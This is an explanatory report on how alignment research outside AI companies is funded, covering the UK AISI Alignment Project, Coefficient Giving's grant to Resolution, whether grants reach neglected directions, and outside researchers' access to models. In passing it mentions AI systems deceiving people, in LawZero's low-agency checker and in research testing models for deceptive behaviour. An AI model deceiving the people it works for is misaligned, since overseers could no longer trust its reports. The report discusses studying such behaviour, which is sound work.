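The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs one of the largest open competitions for alignment research, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

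Several competing developers helped pay for it. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business joined at the start, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined later. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". This is the closest rival developers have come to a joint research budget, although a public body chooses what to fund and the work is done outside their labs.

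UK AISI told applicants to the fund that it had deliberately chosen areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) lists information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science and benchmark design among the fund's priorities. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, by an outside reader, calls the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

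The funder's own interests still shaped the list. UK AISI acknowledged that many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate because its staff and collaborators had worked on those subjects. It also invited proposals on problems outside the list.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use of the results and strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. Two rounds of approval can filter out unusual ideas as well as bad ones, and it is harder to show that an untried idea is feasible. But the criteria rewarded innovation, and UK AISI helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before the final decision.

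Some of the winners work on directions that few developers pursue. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to make it less likely to deceive anyone. This is safety by design, which only Google DeepMind among the leading developers appeared to pursue. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

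The field is small, and the people who advise funders are often active researchers. The UK government, for example, announced that Yoshua Bengio would sit on the advisory board of the Alignment Project. Pooling money may also reduce the number of independent judgments. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, who could have run separate competitions with different reviewers. A common fund saves administration and avoids paying twice for the same proposal, but an applicant it rejects has fewer other funders to apply to.

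**A large grant to one organization.** Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a more concentrated grant in 2026, committing up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that wants to do rigorous alignment research on a scale closer to that of the leading developers. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

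At the Alignment Project's average grant, the same money would pay for about 265 projects. They could explore many more ideas, but few could hire a large team or run expensive experiments. Resolution, as a single well-funded organization, can do both. Its managers are independent of the developers, but Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the money on to other researchers and to seek more donors later.

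Philanthropic support for this research used to be much smaller. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in the year before the British fund began. One foundation's change of plan can therefore greatly affect what researchers outside companies work on.

### Does outside money pay for new directions?

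A grant widens the range only if it funds a direction that nobody would otherwise have pursued. In the earlier example, two competitors cover the cheapest 80 of 100 directions. An outside funder with about 8.6 to spend could pay for the next ten. If it chose at random from all 100, the same money would support about 17 directions, but only three or four would be new.

UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund addresses part of this problem. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and UK AISI asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can show that their project needs the money, but usually not that no developer is privately working on the same idea. Funders would choose better if developers told them in confidence which directions they were pursuing and which they had abandoned.

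Outside funding could also displace developers' research. If a public fund pays for a research direction and publishes the results, a developer that had planned the same work has less reason to do it. This does little harm if the developer moves its researchers to another safety direction, but it might move them to products instead. The risk is smallest in directions that no developer was likely to fund.

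Some research directions take many years, and grant programmes can be unreliable. UK AISI expected to open another round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it was planning other academic grants. Researchers who have just entered a neglected field may leave if the money stops after one round.

Governments also tend to spend more on dangers that have already appeared. Britain's autumn 2026 budget followed several security incidents involving AI models. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), it set aside more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for UK AISI, £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber defence. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes UK AISI mainly as a body that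 tests powerful models before release. Some of the money may reach alignment research, but the named programmes mostly cover risks that developers also have strong reasons to study.

Few governments spend as much on AI safety as Britain. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million.

### Do outsiders have the models and computing power they need?

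Research directions differ in the model access and computing power they require. A mathematician working on computational complexity may need neither a large model nor much computing power. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals, and those who build model organisms need to train the model. Researchers can do both kinds of work with models that anyone can download, but they cannot learn from those models alone whether a method also works on the most advanced private ones.

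The Alignment Project came with up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. Divided equally among 60 projects, the full amount would be about £83,000 each, enough for many experiments on small models but not for training a very large one. The Alignment Project also offers credits for using developers' models over the internet, which let researchers question a model and study its answers to test oversight methods or look for deceptive behaviour. This access does not ordinarily let them see the model's internal workings or change its training freely.

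Even a government institute such as UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation, because it tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, it wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. In October, the British AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

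A university researcher with a grant has much less bargaining power than a government. Developers also have reasons to be selective about whom they help, since an outside team might leak information or publish evidence that a product is dangerous. They have least reason to help outsiders with the research they neglect because its results could embarrass them, such as demonstrations that a model can deceive people.

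Access to models can also follow the funder's priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits and model access to Britain's biosecurity programme, about 40 times the computing credits announced for the Alignment Project. Funders that want to widen the range of research could negotiate similar terms for neglected alignment directions, and ask for permission to inspect and retrain models as well as use them.
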